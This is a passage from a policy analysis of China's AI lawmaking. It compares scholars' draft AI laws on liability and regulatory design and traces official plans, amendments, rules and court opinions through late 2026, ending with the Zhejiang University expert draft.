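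| Who pays if the chatbot causes harm? | The company, unless it proves it was not at fault (Art. 66) | The company, if it breached its duties; if the chatbot is critical, unless it proves it was not at fault (Art. 85) |
| Who pays for a wrong diagnosis? | A developer or provider that breached its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault (Art. 66) | The hospital, if at fault; the company too, if it breached its own duties (Art. 86) |

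Under the March 2024 draft, whether the hospital needs a permit depends on other legislation. Article 49 mentions only statutes and State Council regulations, so the CAC apparently could not create a permit through its own rules. The Model Law relies on a list that doesn't exist yet. If diagnostic AI were on it, the hospital would need permission before it began adapting the model.

The hospital's legal role is also uncertain. Under the Model Law, it is a provider if it offers AI commercially or to the public. If its doctors only consult the system internally, it looks more like a user. It would then have no duty to register or assess the risk as a provider, and Article 66 would not make it liable, so an injured patient would have to sue it under other laws. The March 2024 draft is equally unclear about whether the hospital must register and assess the risk, but its Article 86 does cover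 users.

Diagnostic AI seems likely to be designated as critical AI because it affects people's lives. If officials did designate it and treated the hospital as its provider, the hospital would have to prove it was not at fault. It would probably have trouble blaming the software, since Article 72 makes the AI's answer only a reference for the doctor. The company would share liability under Article 90 only if the hospital used the model illegally, and an honest misdiagnosis normally isn't illegal use. The patient could still argue that the company had breached its own duties or sold a defective product.

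The later Version 2.0 of the Model Law exempts providers with few users from registration, an exemption that might cover the hospital. Version 3.0 adds the safe harbor for generative AI that Zhou and colleagues describe, which could protect the company if nobody can establish what caused the error.

### Is one draft centralized and the other flexible?

Wang and colleagues contrast the Model Law's "centralized, precautionary framework" with the March 2024 draft's "flexible, tiered system". The Model Law is centralized in that it alone creates a single national regulator, but it is precautionary only for systems on its negative list, which need a permit before research begins.

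The March 2024 draft and the Model Law both have tiers, but they differ in when officials intervene. Under the March 2024 draft, officials would designate a system as critical and then supervise it, instead of approving it in advance.

It is fair to call the grading standards "flexible" because officials can revise them, but officials can revise the negative list too. Wang and colleagues also make the March 2024 draft sound less demanding than it is. They write that its compliance obligations begin only after designation, but Articles 41 to 48 apply to ordinary AI from the start. They contrast the draft with pre-approval "for all AI technologies", which the Model Law doesn't require either. They also say that developers of critical AI must prove they were not at fault, but Article 85 puts that burden on providers.

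Zhou and colleagues' published list of the creators of version 3.0 of the Model Law includes names matching all five of the paper's authors. The paper covers the Model Law only up to version 2.0. The overlap doesn't seem to have biased them toward the Model Law, because they present the rival draft as a move away from "rigid regulation".

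## Whether China needs one AI law and will pass it

Daum told MIT Technology Review in early 2024 that a law on generative AI content "makes sense, but just AI? We'll see what happens." He doubted that AI as a whole is a good subject for one law, but he did not predict that China would fail to pass one or judge either of the scholars' drafts. The Wire China published an interview with him in 2025, but only subscribers can read it, so the 2024 remark is the main public evidence of his view.

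### Is AI a sensible subject for one law?

Two arguments support his doubt, although the remark is too short to show how much weight he gives each. One is that AI is hard to define. The term covers software that ranks videos, checks scans for tumors or steers cars. A narrow legal definition would miss some of these, and a broad one would include ordinary programs that nobody worries about.

The other is that the harm usually depends on what people use the system for. Health officials already know how to judge a diagnostic device, and traffic law already deals with collisions. Lawmakers can adapt those rules without first deciding what counts as AI. Sometimes existing law needs no adapting. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, an article for the prosecutors' newspaper, Zhong Yiming (2026) describes a company that supplied training data for generative models and processed people's faces without the legally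 required privacy assessment. The local police penalized it and ordered it to fix the problem.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, made a similar argument in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He said industries use AI so differently that a law meant to cover everything could end up as empty principles. He wants a single law eventually, but thinks lawmakers should first understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work.

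To test the worry about definitions against the scholars' drafts, suppose a small firm sells shops a simple program that forecasts how many umbrellas they will need. The March 2024 draft probably covers the program, so the firm would have to assess the program's security before selling it. The Model Law's definition of AI requires some autonomy but doesn't specify how much, so the firm couldn't be sure whether it had to register under version 1.0.

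The definition matters much less for dangerous systems, because their heaviest duties depend on whether officials also put them on the negative list or designate them as critical. Daum's doubt is therefore strongest for ordinary software, where a loose definition creates paperwork with little benefit.

Separate rules for each use don't solve the problem either. China has one set of rules for "deep synthesis" and another for "generative AI", though Daum himself saw hardly any difference between the two. A company can waste as much time working out which of two narrow rules applies as it would working out whether its product is AI.

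### What a statute could add

Supporters of an AI law can fairly reply that ministry rules can't settle some legal questions, and copyright is the clearest example. The 2023 generative AI rules forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when they train a model. Zeng Lin, a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, explained that a court can use those rules as evidence of how careful a company should have been, but can't use them directly to decide whether the company infringed copyright. That depends on the Copyright Law, which has no clause on training AI.

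A statute could also settle which agency is in charge. The CAC cannot command other ministries, so it brings them in as co-signatories when it finishes a rule. Sheehan described the ministries as competitive and thought the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved from online content to cars, finance and advanced research. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) compare China's AI legislation with the EU's in *人工智能立法*. They list five weaknesses in China's legislation, including a lack of clarity about who regulates AI, and recommend a general law with specific rules beneath it.

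Other supporters point to gaps between the rules. Each ministry writes rules for its own field, but a single AI product can raise privacy, copyright and public security issues at once. A national law could set common duties and create a permit system, as the Model Law would.

This is a strong case for new statutes but a weaker one for a single statute. To address the copyright problem, Zeng proposes amending the Copyright Law and having the courts issue interpretations and guiding cases. A comprehensive law also would not necessarily create a single authority, since the March 2024 draft leaves supervision with the existing departments.

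A general law would be most useful for matters that come up in every field, such as who investigates an accident, what a company must register and how developers and providers share responsibility. Zhi wants the legislature to move algorithm registration and security assessment out of ministry rules and into higher-ranking law. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that AI legislation should concentrate on a framework that sets out which values the industry has to take seriously and who decides which questions by what procedure. A law like that could be much shorter than either scholars' draft. Daum's doubt would also apply less to it, because most of the limits on AI would stay in the rules for particular uses.

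### Forecasts and legislative plans

Sheehan predicted in July 2023 that China would probably release a comprehensive law "in the years ahead". He called it a capstone that officials would place on a growing set of targeted rules. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who has edited DigiChina, thought a draft, but not a final law, was likely in 2024.

Webster was right about the final law but wrong about an official draft, unless officials wrote one and kept it private. Sheehan gave no deadline, so the delay doesn't refute his forecast, but the lack of a deadline also makes the forecast hard to disprove.

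The government's plans show how its commitment changed:

| Plan | Commitment on AI legislation |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | Preparing to submit a draft AI Law to the legislature |
| State Council, 2024 | The same |
| State Council, 2025 | No higher priority, and apparently no longer a named bill |
| State Council, 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development", and improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses |
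| Standing Committee, 2026 | Research and draft legislation on AI's "healthy development", and review it if circumstances allow |

The State Council's plans distinguish bills it intends to submit that year from bills it is "preparing to submit". The second label means that officials are working on a bill but have not committed to finishing it within the year. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the AI law was listed as "preparing to submit" for the second year running.

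The 2025 plan is the hardest to interpret. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the law had not risen in priority. China Briefing, a business information site, goes further, saying that China removed a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 agenda in favor of pilots, standards and targeted rules. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes a turn away from standalone legislation. These accounts are compatible if officials dropped the named bill but kept a looser commitment to legislate on AI. They probably did, since the plans for 2026 also refer to AI's "healthy development".

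The legislature was no more eager. Its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised in March 2025 to strengthen research on AI legislation, which MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) took as a sign of caution. The best evidence for Daum's doubt is that the government slowed work on the general law that year while continuing to write specific ones.

### Wang Hongyu's reasons for caution

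Wang Hongyu, an official in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, had already explained the caution in a speech in Beijing on July 11, 2024. The commission helps the legislature write laws. According to Geopolitechs, he accepted that AI carries risks but warned against exaggerating them, because too much emphasis on safety could make China lose its competitive position. He cited Britain's 1865 Red Flag Act, which made someone walk in front of early motor vehicles, as an example of a law that held back an industry.

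Wang wanted lawmakers to start with what they already have:

- Courts and legislators should interpret existing law flexibly, for example on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work.
- Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses, as they had for self-driving cars.
- For urgent problems, lawmakers could pass short laws or amend existing ones.

A general AI law would deal only with common, basic questions and would have to fit with the laws on privacy, data and cybersecurity. Wang noted that different uses need different risk categories, qualifications and rules on liability. This is close to Daum's question, but Wang was describing how to write the law and didn't suggest abandoning it.

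It is unclear how much authority the speech had. Geopolitechs calls Wang the director of the research office and treats the speech as the institution's position. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) calls him a division chief there, a lower post. The speech was at least more than a passing remark, because Wang built on it in an article that MLex reported in April 2026, where he added new priorities and again favored a tailored approach.

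Geopolitechs concluded from the speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years. More than two years later, its forecast has been the most accurate.

### Amendments, new rules and court guidance

The legislature followed Wang's third suggestion in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law. Before the vote, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission described the new AI provisions as a response to recent developments, according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025). The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. It creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a statutory basis, as Legal 500 points out.

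The amendment probably makes a comprehensive law less urgent, since the CAC can now cite a statute that mentions AI. But the amendment doesn't create a permit system or a new regulator, so it doesn't affect the other arguments for a comprehensive law.

In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for another single use of AI, services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, such as AI companions. It issued the final version with four other agencies on April 10, 2026. The rules treat emotional dependence as a separate risk, according to an account from the University of Cologne, which cites users who formed relationships lasting months or years with AI partners.

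This is good evidence for regulating AI use by use. The CAC went from a public draft to final rules in less than four months, while the general law had been on and off official plans for almost three years without a public bill. Emotional dependence is also a risk specific to certain uses, so a duty to watch for it makes sense for an AI girlfriend but not for a program that inspects factory parts.

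Officials continued in the same way. On May 8 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which DLA Piper describes as systems that can perceive, remember, decide and act on their own. On September 7 the Supreme People's Court published opinions on how judges should handle AI disputes. People's Daily Online's *最高法意见划出边界，助力AI跑得更快、更稳* (2026) reports that the opinions cover faked faces and voices, price discrimination by algorithm and accidents involving self-driving cars. Under the opinions, using another person's face or voice without permission to make and spread a recognizable virtual figure violates that person's rights.

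The court's opinions match the first item on Wang's list. They also weaken the claim that only an AI law can fill the gaps, at least for disputes between private parties. They help less with prevention, because a court normally acts after someone has been harmed and can't set up a licensing office.

### The push for a general law in 2026

As these narrower measures appeared, officials began promising faster work on the general law. Justice Minister He Rong said on March 12 that the state would speed up research into AI legislation, according to Trivium China's *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026). In its May 11 plan, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation. On the same day, however, the Standing Committee listed AI legislation among its preparatory projects, which did not commit it to reviewing a bill in 2026.

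On July 31, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up legislative work on the AI law. He linked this to AI's effects on the economy and jobs, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

The announcement that attracted attention in November also came from the NDRC. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference on November 3 that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes a two-part plan. General legislation would form the main structure of China's AI law, and separate legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, alongside safety standards and ethical rules for every stage of an AI system's life.

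Most of this was already in the State Council's May plan. The announcement is still evidence for Sheehan's forecast, because it shows officials want a general law and expect it to sit above narrower ones. It also partly supports Daum, since the government evidently doesn't think one law will be enough. But the NDRC is not the legislature, and Caixin's report gives no date for a bill. At that point China had no national AI statute, and the government had not published a draft of one.

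### What the "Zhejiang University version" is

Another scholars' draft, easily mistaken for the official one, had appeared a month earlier. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) identifies the "Zhejiang University version" as an expert proposal from the university's law school and three research institutes. The proposal has no more legal standing than the Model Law or the March 2024 draft. Its drafters call it version 1.0 and plan to revise it.

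The draft has 99 articles, down from 174 in the first attempt. The team spent nearly half a year on it and visited more than 20 companies, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the institutes, argues that danger comes from a mismatch between a system's capability, the reliability of its judgment and the task people give it. The draft grades capability and reliability on four levels each and the task on three, which allows 48 combinations.

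Sun gives the example of medical imaging, where a system that analyzes large numbers of scans quickly may still reason poorly about a rare disease. Under his approach, a hospital could use it for routine scans but shouldn't leave difficult cases entirely to it. A system that performs badly can be used for simpler work instead of being scrapped.

The draft makes a serious attempt to answer the argument for regulating AI use by use, because the same product would face different requirements for different tasks. It presumes that a task has a high impact if it involves, for example, health, personal freedom, education, employment or the courts. It also prohibits some applications outright, which neither the Model Law's first version nor the March 2024 draft does.

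But the definitional problem returns in another form. Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test a system's "cognitive maturity", how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how the results would affect liability. Until it does, two inspectors could grade the same diagnostic system differently.

Even if officials borrow from this draft, they have to write their own bill and get it through the legislature. At the legislature's usual pace, a bill that reached the Standing Committee in January 2027 would pass between July 2027 and March 2028.
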